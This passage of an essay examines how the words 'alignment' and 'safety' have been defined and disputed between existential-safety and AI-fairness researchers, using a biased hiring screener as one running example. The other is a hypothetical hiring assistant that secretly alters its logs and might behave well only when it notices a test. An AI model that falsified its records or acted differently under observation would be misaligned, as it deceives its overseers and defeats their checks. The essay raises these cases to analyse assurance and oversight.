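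That last clause made one of fairness researchers' main subjects part of the definition of alignment. The screener fails on harmlessness, and the assistant fails on honesty. Askell and colleagues chose the three words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. They admitted that the criteria were partly subjective and could conflict, and that people and cultures would disagree about harm. They wrote that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment and how far they have achieved it.

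"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) responded to two objections. Some critics considered alignment speculative. The paper replied that researchers should take the social effects of current models seriously, and that a helpful, honest and harmless model would reduce the damage those models do. Other critics expected extremely capable systems to pose a different kind of problem, and the paper answered that it made sense to start with the systems that existed.

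The definition makes discrimination a case of misalignment, and Abbott's theory predicts this kind of redescription. A company could now count work on bias as alignment work and give it to an alignment team. But Askell and colleagues had a scientific reason for a broad definition, since it gives examiners reason to test a model in many ways. The definition alone also doesn't show that fairness researchers lost any work.

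A few months later, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defined alignment as acting in accordance with the user's intention, including implicit intentions such as staying truthful and not being biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. Christiano was one of the twenty authors, although his own idea of intent is much narrower. Joint papers involve compromises, so it would be unfair to call him inconsistent for this.

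Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. OpenAI named the result InstructGPT.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the sort of work OpenAI's customers wanted, spending more on alignment was a better investment than building larger models.

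The results on bias were much less impressive. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when instructed to be respectful. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests that use pairs of sentences to reveal stereotypes. One version scored as more biased after an instruction to be respectful, although Ouyang and colleagues thought the instructed models might just have become more confident in their answers, stereotyped or not. When asked for maximally biased text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that in most cases it did what the user asked, even if that could lead to real harm.

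Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) similarly reports that the trained models' gender biases correlated very strongly with those of the underlying models. The paper also raises the worry that such training aligns a model only "on the surface". Both companies had included freedom from bias in their definitions of alignment, but their techniques improved helpfulness far more than they reduced bias.

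### Whose values?

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues described whose preferences had shaped InstructGPT, and they did not claim to have aligned it with humanity. The contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers' own preferences also counted, because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases. The preferences of OpenAI's customers counted too, because their requests made up most of the training data. For most of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's employees.

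To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons, which made it harder to see where people disagreed. They suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority group, the preferences of contractors from that group should perhaps count for more. They thought that satisfying everyone at once was impossible, and proposed models that different groups could adapt to their own values, an idea that others later developed as "pluralistic alignment". These points came from OpenAI's own alignment team, though an auditor from the fairness community might have raised most of them.

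In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind divided alignment into a technical part, how to get values into a machine, and a normative part, which values to put there. He doubted that researchers could finish the first and leave the second for later, as many hoped to do. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise total reward, which resembles utilitarianism, the view that one should produce the greatest total happiness. Rights are harder to fit into such a system, because a larger total is not supposed to override them. The choice of technique may therefore have favoured some moral theories before anyone discussed them.

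Gabriel then distinguished six things a system might align with. The first is a person's instructions, but following them literally can have very bad results. For example, a program trained to maximise its score in a racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Expressed intentions are safer, because the system has to grasp what the person meant, but people can intend foolish or cruel things.

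A system could instead infer revealed preferences from what people do. The screener does this well because it reproduces the pattern in the employer's past ratings. Gabriel warned that such data can reflect "entrenched discrimination", and that people who have had few opportunities may ask for less because they have learned to expect less. Using informed preferences, which are what people would want if they were rational and knew the facts, removes honest mistakes, but a rational, well-informed employer can still be prejudiced.

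A system could also be aligned with a person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them. But people's interests can still conflict, and theft can be in the thief's interest. The last of the six options is values, where the system does what an individual or a society defines as what it morally ought to do. Gabriel preferred this option because principles can combine respect for people's wishes with limits on what they may do to others. He thought the task was to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and that this didn't require discovering the true moral theory first.

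He also distinguished a minimalist aim, tying AI to some plausible account of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist aim, getting AI to follow the best account for a whole society or the world. This distinction explains part of the dispute between the two communities, who can disagree without misunderstanding each other. Someone who expects machines to kill everyone has good reason to settle for the minimalist aim, while someone who studies biased hiring will find it inadequate if it permits biased screening.

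Most alignment research nonetheless continued to assume a single human operator and a single machine. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes this focus and argues that alignment also has a social and political side, because otherwise some people will impose their values on others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) was still asking whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well. Its example is a model that satisfies its users' preferences but harms other people by spreading misinformation that gets clicks.

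### An empty signifier

By 2023, "alignment" had so many definitions that Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues questioned whether the word meant anything definite. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, published that year, they found papers that aligned AI with people's standards, wants, motives, intents, expectations, goals, communication norms, values and several kinds of preference. Some writers used the word to mean avoiding harm and suffering, or even preventing distant existential risks.

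Kirk and colleagues applied the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term "empty signifier" to "alignment". An empty signifier is a word without a fixed meaning that different groups fill with their own. It can rally people behind an aim that hardly anyone opposes, such as aligned AI. Laclau thought a group could also gain authority over everyone else by getting its own meaning of such a word accepted as the universal one.

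A boundary object's vagueness is less harmful, since everyone at the museum knew which bird specimen they were discussing. Kirk and colleagues argue that "alignment" can stay vague only as long as it stays abstract. Once a company hires people to judge a model's answers, it has to either tell them what to look for or let them decide for themselves.

They therefore asked researchers to state two choices. The first is whether to collect judgements about something broad, such as which answer is better, or a specific quality, such as honesty. The second is who defines the quality. Researchers can write detailed rules and treat disagreement among the judges as error, or leave the definition open and treat disagreement as information. For the screener, a company could ask people which of two shortlists they prefer, or ask specifically about fairness. It could then tell them to apply the four-fifths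 guideline, or let applicants, managers and lawyers judge fairness as they see it. Each choice would give a different measure of whether the screener is aligned.

Researchers do not always notice whether they are treating disagreement between people as a difference of opinion or as error. Kirk and colleagues point to a paper on training models to summarise text, in which Ziegler and colleagues call the judging of summaries subjective and, on the same page, discuss averaging away the "noise" in people's answers.

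The long list of meanings shows that researchers disagreed about the word or used it carelessly, but not that anyone kept it vague to gain power. Supporting Laclau's stronger idea would require a case where a group resisted a clear definition because the ambiguity helped it. Kirk and colleagues were trying to improve research practice, not to find such a case.

### How the two hiring systems fare

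The table applies the main definitions to the screener and the assistant. The last row uses a specific test with a fixed rule, which is one of the options Kirk and colleagues describe.

| Sense of alignment | Screener with unequal selection rates | Even-handed assistant that alters its logs |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI (2001): benefits people and does not harm them | No, it shuts out people who could do the job | No, it works against its makers' intent |
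| Value alignment (2014): its goal matches human values | No, its goal leaves out fairness | Only in part, since it is fair but deceptive |
| Aligned with human interests (2014): smarter than humans and reliably pursues beneficial goals | Does not apply | No, nobody can rely on it |
| Interests of the operators (2016) | Yes, unless the unequal rates cost the employer, for example in court | No |
| Intent alignment (2018): tries to do what the operator wants | Yes | No |
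| Helpful, honest and harmless (2021) | No, it is discriminatory | No, it is dishonest |
| User's explicit and implicit intentions (2022) | No, it is biased | No, it misleads |
| Instructions, taken literally | Yes | Yes, if nobody told it to leave the logs alone |
| Revealed preferences | Yes, it copies past ratings | No, the staff's checks show that they want honest logs |
| Informed preferences | Depends on the employer | No |
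| Moral values that people could accept as fair | No | No |
| A test of selection rates alone | No | Yes |

The screener does well if only the employer's interests count, but badly if the applicants' interests count too. The assistant's shortlist is fair, but the assistant passes only if nobody asks about the logs. An existential safety researcher would probably find the assistant more alarming, because a more capable system that behaved the same way could hide something much worse. A fairness researcher would object to the screener first, but would also object to the assistant, because a company that cannot inspect its hiring records cannot explain its decisions to the people it rejects.

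The last row also illustrates one of the confusions that worry Krueger, between alignment and what he calls the assurance problem, which is how anyone can tell whether an AI is aligned. An employer who checked only the assistant's selection rates would be satisfied with it. Developers do not write a model's goals into it directly. They reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, and it is hard to see afterwards what goals the model has learned. Krueger argues in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that when companies say a model is aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them, and that they cannot or will not provide strong evidence.

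He also objects to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Models have always misbehaved sometimes, so it is more useful to ask how much alignment is enough, though nobody knows. The answer depends partly on which sense of the word people have in mind. A translation app only has to translate on request, but an agent that acts on its own needs a much better understanding of its owner's values, because the owner may not be able to take back control if it gets them wrong. Krueger thinks many researchers who call today's models "pretty aligned" have only systems like the translation app in mind, while companies are moving towards autonomous agents. Methods that work now may also fail on smarter systems, particularly if companies use AI to design them.

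People have used "alignment" to mean the technical problem, the goal of keeping AI from destroying humanity, any technical work towards that goal, and the existential safety community itself. The last use bears on who may speak for alignment, because a fairness researcher who studies whether a model serves human values can be doing alignment research in one sense and still be outside the community.

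Krueger believes that these confusions all make the situation look better than it is. He is an existential safety researcher, and he mainly criticizes colleagues who assume that solving alignment would be enough to make AI go well. If he were simply doing boundary work, he would be expected to save such criticism for the other side, so this counts a little against that explanation. He worries that AI could be perfectly aligned with companies that care about profit and not about people, or with a small group that uses it to seize power. A screening system that does what an employer wants but turns away the wrong applicants is a minor version of the same problem.

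## How existential safety researchers set the limits of their field

Existential safety researchers have argued about the word "safety" as well as "alignment". Over roughly a decade, they have called their field AI safety, long-term safety, AI alignment, AGI safety, AI existential safety and, half-jokingly, AI notkilleveryoneism. Some of these names cover more of the problems that fairness researchers study than others do.

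### Accidents and related problems

Much of the early technical agenda came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They focused on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the running example of a robot that cleans an office. If its designers choose its goal badly, the robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. If the goal is right but people can rarely check the robot's work, it may throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers. Even with a good goal and good feedback, it may learn badly. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

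Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" before turning to "another class of problem", accidents. Near the end, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", they listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They called research on these topics urgent and promising, and said many of them overlapped with accidents or were closely related to them.

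Under this wording, fairness is separate from accidents but is still a safety problem. Elsewhere, though, they mention that public discussions often use "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk, a usage that would exclude fairness.

Under Amodei and colleagues' definition, whether discrimination counts as an accident depends on what the designer intended. If an employer wanted a hiring screener to find people like its best-rated staff, and it did so by favouring one group, the result was not an accident. The same shortlist would be an accident if the employer had wanted a fair one, though the rejected applicants are equally badly off in both cases. Some of the accident research was also close to fairness research. Amodei and colleagues proposed building a speech recogniser that detects when it is likely to be wrong, and testing it on noisy and accented speech. A fairness auditor would also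 have reason to test how well it handles different accents.

Raji and Dobbe later returned to the agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). For three of the five problems, they found a real use of AI that fitted the description and looked for what the original framework had missed. They accepted the list's descriptions of what can go wrong but questioned whether sorting failures by steps in technical design captures enough of the cause.

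Amodei and colleagues distinguished themselves more sharply from what they called the "Futurist Community", which included MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical and their own as the empirical study of practical problems. They argued that one could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to needless speculation.

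This is what Gieryn calls expansion. Advocates of a subject that many machine-learning researchers associated with futurists were claiming a place for it in ordinary machine learning, and they stressed whatever made it look like it belonged there. They also had a good scientific reason for this, since people can run experiments on a cleaning robot but not on a superintelligence. They did not shun the futurists, however. They thanked Jessica Taylor, lead author of MIRI's 2016 agenda, for helpful discussions, and expected their research to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

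### Legitimacy, dilution, renaming

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, David Krueger describes the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make existential safety research legitimate by widening the field to include work such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He thinks this partly worked, but the term then became diluted. When Krueger joined the British government's AI safety institute as a research director, his fellow research director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. According to Krueger, people had popularised the term "existential safety" to counter this dilution.

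Krueger's account is worth taking seriously because he was there and is describing his own side. He offers the first step as his own view of other people's motives. *Concrete Problems* fits that view, but it would read much the same if it had been written sincerely.

"Dilution" also suggests that the word originally belonged to existential safety researchers. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that "safety" has since expanded to cover two new kinds of concern, systemic injustice and existential risk, as well as milder harms, such as damage to a chatbot user's mood. On this history, both research communities adopted the word after safety engineers, who could object to either community's use of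 it.

For a while people distinguished "short-term safety" from "long-term safety". Krueger recalls that this distinction grouped fairness, accountability and transparency with self-driving cars, although hardly anyone worked on both. It also implied that existential risk was far away, which he never believed. As boundary-work, the distinction served existential safety researchers poorly, because it suggested to funders and officials that existential risk could wait. It makes more sense as a sincere guess about timing that many people in the field later dropped.

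"AI alignment" then replaced "AI safety" as the name of the field. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* dates the change to April 2018, when Rohin Shah started a newsletter under that name, and July 2018, when the Alignment Forum opened. Wikipedia's editors renamed their "motivation control" section "alignment" in April 2020. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger explained that "alignment" was now more popular and more specific to existential safety.

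Yudkowsky also had a technical objection to "safety", which did not depend on who else was using the word. He pointed out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down, because staying up is part of what a bridge is for. He thought that good behaviour should likewise be part of building an advanced AI, and that "safety" made it sound like an extra.

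### Existential safety and notkilleveryoneism

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that "AI safety" should cover "research on any safety issue arising from the use of AI systems", large or small, and used the narrower term "existential safety" for their own subject. This was the opposite of the approach in Krueger's account of 2015. Critch argued that using "AI safety" without qualification misled people who were looking for one kind of safety research and found the other.

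Existential safety researchers did not place fairness under safety. They observed that many problems of fairness, accountability and transparency pose no immediate and direct risk to anyone's body or property, so people do not often count them as safety problems, a standard close to the engineers' test. But they expected some of these problems to become matters of existential safety as AI grows more powerful, just as a badly governed institution can endanger the public today. They added that leaving other issues out of their report was not a judgement of their importance.

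Anyone who thought extinction was a real possibility would want a term for preventing it, even without rivals. One could still call the new name protective boundary-work, since it kept other people's projects from setting the agenda. But Critch and Krueger gave up the broader and better-known term, which would be an odd choice if they were trying to expand their field.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, had more mixed reasons for his choice of name. In 2020 he was publishing an introduction to the subject when a reader passed on Critch's complaint and suggested a more specific title, perhaps with "extinction" in it. Ngo granted that the complaint was reasonable, but he thought "extinction" would use up "weirdness points" by making the series sound less respectable, and he leaned towards "AGI safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the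 full range of intellectual work that people do. Ngo also thought the name was justified because AGI would have such large effects that anyone discussing its safety would naturally be discussing humanity's survival.

The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) defined the narrower term. Research qualifies if it analyses the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or which kinds of research could reduce that risk. Arguing that the field's existing lists of technical problems are misguided also qualifies. A fairness researcher could therefore qualify by arguing that unaccountable companies are more likely to cause such a catastrophe than rogue machines. Making a hiring program fairer would not qualify by itself, because the work must address existential risk.

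Yudkowsky complained that the older names had drifted from their meaning, and campaigned for "AI notkilleveryoneism". In March 2023, MIRI (2023) published a post about a kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". Paul Christiano found the new name amusing and had some sympathy for it, but very little for the complaint. He replied that "alignment" had never meant only that AI does not kill everyone. In his opinion, the community had defined its terms badly and built disputed claims about the world into the definitions. He particularly disliked Yudkowsky's broad definition of alignment as research into making advanced AI produce good outcomes, which he noted would include any AI ethics work that helped produce such outcomes.

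Of these names, "notkilleveryoneism" comes closest to what Gieryn calls expulsion, because it excludes people who call making a chatbot more obliging "alignment." The name did not spread widely. It is also very poorly suited to winning professorships, so a sincere belief that everyone may die explains the choice better than a wish for status does.

The belief also changes what "safe" means. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* considers an AGI powerful enough to end the period in which some other AI could destroy the world. It argues that anyone who could deploy such an AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people would probably have solved most of the alignment problem, because they could then easily make the risk much smaller. The post does not recommend accepting those odds, but "safety" is still a strange word for a goal when a nearly 50% chance of killing over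 a billion people counts as most of the way there.

The terms "alignment" and "safety" have since swapped connotations again. Krueger reports that a researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." He thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

### How the field recruits and sustains itself

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), published in the journal First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the social, intellectual and organisational practices that had developed the AI safety community and kept it going. In a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ahmed summarised the four settings they analysed: forums and career advice, forecasts, research papers, and prizes.

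Ahmed and colleagues found that these activities reinforce one another, so that building the community and producing its knowledge are hard to separate. The activities could also set the field's boundary, even if no one states it. Career advisers have to decide which jobs count as safety jobs, and prize judges have to decide what a good answer looks like. A student who has followed the advice, read the forecasts and entered the competition will have absorbed a view of which problems matter. The researchers also found members spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they could continue to influence public debate about AI.

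Ahmed discussed her team's findings on a podcast with Hendrix (2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). She traced the project to 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. Ahmed had long noticed a close-knit group at AI events and wanted to know what would happen when it suddenly became rich. She said some outsiders joined only for the funding, including computer science professors who took a grant to get out of a semester's teaching and did not look into the ideas behind the money. Others told her that they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community.

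These details suggest that the group was not completely closed, since people could join, at least at the edges, without accepting its beliefs. A description of the practices is not enough to show that they kept fairness researchers out. That would take evidence such as a comparison of who applied for posts and prizes with who got them.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities, including the one they call AI ethics, so their study cannot show whether existential safety researchers are unusually insular. Fairness researchers also have conferences, fellowships and people they tend to hire, as does nearly every young field. The study appeared in a special issue about power in AI, edited by Jenna Burrell, who placed herself roughly in the AI ethics community, and Jacob Metcalf. They gathered papers that had struggled to find a publisher, some of which earlier reviewers had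 found too negative about the community they described. The contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf maintained that the papers were empirical, and this review process does not make the findings false. But it meant that critics of existential safety research reviewed a study of that field, and a sympathetic specialist might have caught different errors.

### The case for one field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field would do better with wider limits. Their argument depends on a distinction between the concept people think they are using and the concept that governs how they use a word. Similarly, a nightclub may say it admits people who are smartly dressed, while its doormen admit people they know.

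They first argue that AI safety researchers claim to use a broad concept of safety, which covers any work to reduce harm from AI. Their evidence includes *Concrete Problems*, a definition from a Washington research centre and the mission of the American government's AI safety institute.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many existential safety researchers use a narrower concept of safety, one concerned with catastrophes from future systems. The Alignment Forum's stated reason for existing is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. In a 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues define "The AI Safety Problem" as the threat that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that people often treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal to safety.

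Then they ask which concept would be best to have, and judge each candidate by how well it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and how much it helps to reduce harm.

For the first purpose, they point out that most technical safety research uses existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. A concept that covers only one of them hides this shared cause.

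Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imaginary research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm each should prevent. Another considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, so it automatically ranks other useful projects lower and leaves other experts out of political discussions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry about gatekeeping. If two teams ran nearly the same experiment on a present-day model, only the team that already believed in the catastrophic view would describe it as a step towards controlling future machines, so only that team's paper would count as safety research.

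They conclude that research on social and catastrophic harms should share conferences and journals, that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should consider projects that never mention extinction.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because mission statements and definitions are mostly further evidence of what people profess. Papers that reviewers rejected as off-topic, or applications that funders turned down, would be better evidence of which concept people use when they make decisions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also treat Ngo's phrase "AGI safety" as a sign that he rejected the broad concept of AI safety. But Ngo chose the phrase just after granting that "AI safety" covers more than his subject, which suggests that he accepted the broad concept and wanted a name for one part of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate something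 like this objection, and reply that their argument applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever people call it.

The best reply to that stronger claim is that a problem with its own mechanism and stakes needs its own specialists, and those specialists need a name for their field. Medicine as a whole aims to reduce disease, but few people think this is a reason to abolish oncology. An auditor can test the hiring screener by giving it a thousand applications and counting the results. The assistant that altered its logs calls for other methods, because an examiner cannot trust the records and a more capable system might behave well whenever it noticed a test. The stakes also differ, since companies can withdraw a biased product and learn from the mistake, but no one would survive extinction to learn from it.

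Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether the broadening of "safety" has been good overall, but they say keeping some distinctions makes it easier to say who is responsible for what, choose suitable methods, and notice trade-offs. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and find work for people who had lost their jobs.

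In the community that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer, catastrophe research would still come first, but only if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that it would not come first.

Ranking projects by expected harm revives the disagreement that the broad concept of safety was supposed to avoid. Suppose one project is certain to save 100 lives by correcting a faulty medical program, and another might prevent the extinction of 8 billion people. If the second has a one in 100,000 chance of success, it saves 80,000 lives on average. If the chance is one in a billion, it saves 8. Two reviewers who accept the same definition of safety could rank the projects in opposite orders if they estimate that chance differently. A separate field at least lets people who would be in the minority on a review committee continue their work.

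A merger on these terms would also leave out part of what fairness researchers do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions about who may legitimately hold power, or what justice requires for people wronged by an algorithm, are not mainly about reducing harm. A rejected applicant's right to an explanation might matter even if it never improved later decisions. Work on that right may fall outside AI safety as Harding and Kirk-Giannini define it.

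The reply justifies a specialty called existential safety, with its own methods and meetings, but it does not justify giving that specialty sole use of the general name, just as oncologists could not claim to represent all doctors. The tools also overlap. Looking inside a model to find out how it reaches its answers may help to catch a deceptive system, and it may also help to show that a hiring program is using an applicant's race. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is strongest when somebody convenes a panel on "AI safety" in general, because the panel's members will be advising on harms that only some of them have studied.

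## How fairness researchers contested and adopted the word

Some fairness researchers say "alignment" misdescribes what is wrong with AI. Some say the people who use the word most should not speak for AI safety. Others have adopted the word and tried to extend it to problems fairness researchers already studied.

### Systems that do not work

The bluntest rejection came from Raji, Kumar and colleagues at FAccT in 2022. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argued that people worry about what AI will do when it works, although many products on the market don't. It called the fear of losing control to a very intelligent machine "extremely premature". In the researchers' view, worrying about alignment presumes that the industry can already make a system carry out any clearly stated goal, and that the main difficulty left is choosing a good one.

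They started with a database of more than 800 incidents and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a product sold as AI or data-driven failed and caused harm. Some products were built for impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down in conditions their makers had not planned for, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

One case began in Britain in 2014, after journalists found foreign students paying other people to sit their English exams. The testing company used voice recognition to look for cheats and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it had nobody who could check the results. Experts later estimated the error rate at 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 34,000 invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 of them were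 wrong.

"Alignment" describes this failure poorly. Under Christiano's definition, a program that tries to catch cheats but does it badly is still aligned, because he deliberately left skill out of it.

Raji and colleagues made the same criticism of fairness research. They wrote that auditors of hiring software check whether it satisfies the four-fifths guideline but rarely ask whether it can predict who will do the job well. A screener that picked applicants by lottery would normally pass such an audit. They also pointed out a practical advantage of asking whether a product works. If it doesn't, consumer protection and warranty laws may already apply, and nobody has to settle first what counts as fair.

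The best reply to Raji and colleagues is that they misdescribed the field they were rejecting. Many existential safety researchers doubt that engineers can make a system pursue a stated goal, and most of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda concerned that problem. The 283 cases also show how products fail but not how often, because Raji and colleagues chose them for having failed. A bad fraud detector also reveals little about the most capable systems of its day. "Extremely premature" is harder to defend now than in 2022, since the best AI systems have become far more capable. The complaint about untested products has held up better, because a company can still sell a poor product while a much stronger system exists elsewhere.

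In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe argued that accident research should consider everyone a system affects, and not only whether the system matches its designers' intent. Their criticism does not depend on how capable AI is. They drew on a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had not identified her as she crossed the road, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to review operators' behavior but rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Existential safety researchers could accept the criticism without giving up their own views, since careless management would also be dangerous at a company building a superintelligence.

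### Alignment as a company's point of view

After chatbots made alignment a commercial activity, critics turned to the companies doing it. Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, argued in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) that this work was often product development in disguise. Dai compared training on human feedback to the focus groups that companies use to design and market products. Such training may produce a chatbot that "sounds good" but keeps its stereotypes.

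Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One called her Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both described her as shy, studious and diligent. Dai also noticed that some of the principles Anthropic used to train Claude were about how the AI appears. One was to pick the response that "implies" that the AI wants only what is good for humanity, and a system could satisfy that by choosing its words well.

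Comparing two chatbots on one prompt gives only anecdotal evidence, but OpenAI's own tests of InstructGPT support the same conclusion. Contractors strongly preferred its answers, although it did no better on stereotypes. Existential safety researchers such as Krueger have similar doubts, and Dai acknowledges that many people who fear extinction also object to the companies' focus on products. On this point, critics in both communities disagree mainly with the companies.

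A method developed for commercial reasons can still be useful. Dai allows for this and does not ask anyone to give up alignment research.

Dai's argument about extinction is more open to challenge. The essay argues that every route to catastrophe requires people to hand over decisions or resources to algorithms, and that talk of AI's enormous power encourages them to do so. An existential safety researcher could reply that companies have strong commercial reasons to do so whatever anyone says about extinction. A system may also make decisions or take resources without permission, like the hiring assistant that altered its logs.

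Snoswell (2023), a research fellow in AI accountability in Brisbane, objected in *What is 'AI alignment'?* that the word presents companies as "guardians protecting users from rogue AI", when they are building systems that may do harm. He considered the usual goals of alignment both vague and narrow, because an AI could avoid exterminating humanity and still do immense damage. In his view, making AI safe also means dealing with exploited workers, misused data and environmental damage. Above all, he thought that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values count, a decision that belongs to public debate and democratic institutions.

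Democratic control doesn't solve the whole problem, because even after a parliament decides exactly what a hiring system must do, somebody still has to build one that does it when nobody is checking. Snoswell's argument is strong against companies that choose the values themselves, but weaker against research on making a system follow values that others have chosen. He accepted that such research could be useful and objected mainly to the framing.

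These criticisms are mostly substantive disagreement. Raji and colleagues held fairness research to the same standard they used against alignment, which people engaged in boundary-work seldom do. Dai and Snoswell granted that alignment research might help, which anyone trying to exclude it would be unlikely to concede. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of the argument in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, saying that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, partly because it creates an illusion of consensus.

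But Snoswell also complained that alignment researchers lacked diversity and that many had ties to effective altruism. Other fairness researchers had already taken this criticism of the people in the field much further.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and Google

Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team when she and the linguist Emily Bender began a paper on large language models in September 2020. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviewed existing research on the energy such models use and the biases in their training text, and warned that the collections of text had become too large for anyone to document properly. The title compares a language model to a parrot that repeats words without knowing what they imply. The paper also recommended working out before development how a project "supports stakeholder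 values", a phrase an alignment researcher might also have written.

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that in November a Google executive told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru offered to take her own name off if the company explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and said that otherwise she would leave later. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Google replied that her employment would end sooner than she had proposed. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

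Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said the paper fell below the company's standard, partly because it left out newer work on reducing energy use. The FAccT conference accepted it anyway. In February 2021 Google also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had violated its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential documents.

Gebru and others believed that Google was suppressing criticism of a technology it hoped to profit from. Google also had several other groups working on "responsible AI", some of them closer to its product teams. Some people suspected that those groups saw the paper as an intrusion, which would fit Abbott's account of workplace disputes. When 40 employees met that September to discuss the future of language models, two of the other groups attended, but nobody from Gebru's team was invited. Simonite could not establish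 who decided to stop the paper, or why.

This account does not involve existential safety researchers. At least one effective altruist called the two women's dismissals unfair, in *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, and suggested that the two movements ought to be natural allies. But the affair convinced many fairness researchers that they could not hold a company to account from inside it. Conference organisers dropped Google as a sponsor, and Gebru set out to found an independent institute. She and her allies had reason to distrust companies that said they were developing AI safely, and several of the most prominent such companies had close ties to existential safety research.

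### Who may speak for safety

Gebru attacked that connection in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), published that November, just after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. She described effective altruism as overwhelmingly white and male, and argued that its billionaires had steered AI research towards preventing an imagined apocalypse. OpenAI promised AGI that would benefit all of humanity, but its release of GPT-3 set off a race to build ever larger models, which brought the harms that "Stochastic Parrots" had warned about. As an alternative, she offered Te Hiku Media, which makes language technology for te reo Māori under a licence meant to ensure that Māori people benefit first from their own data.

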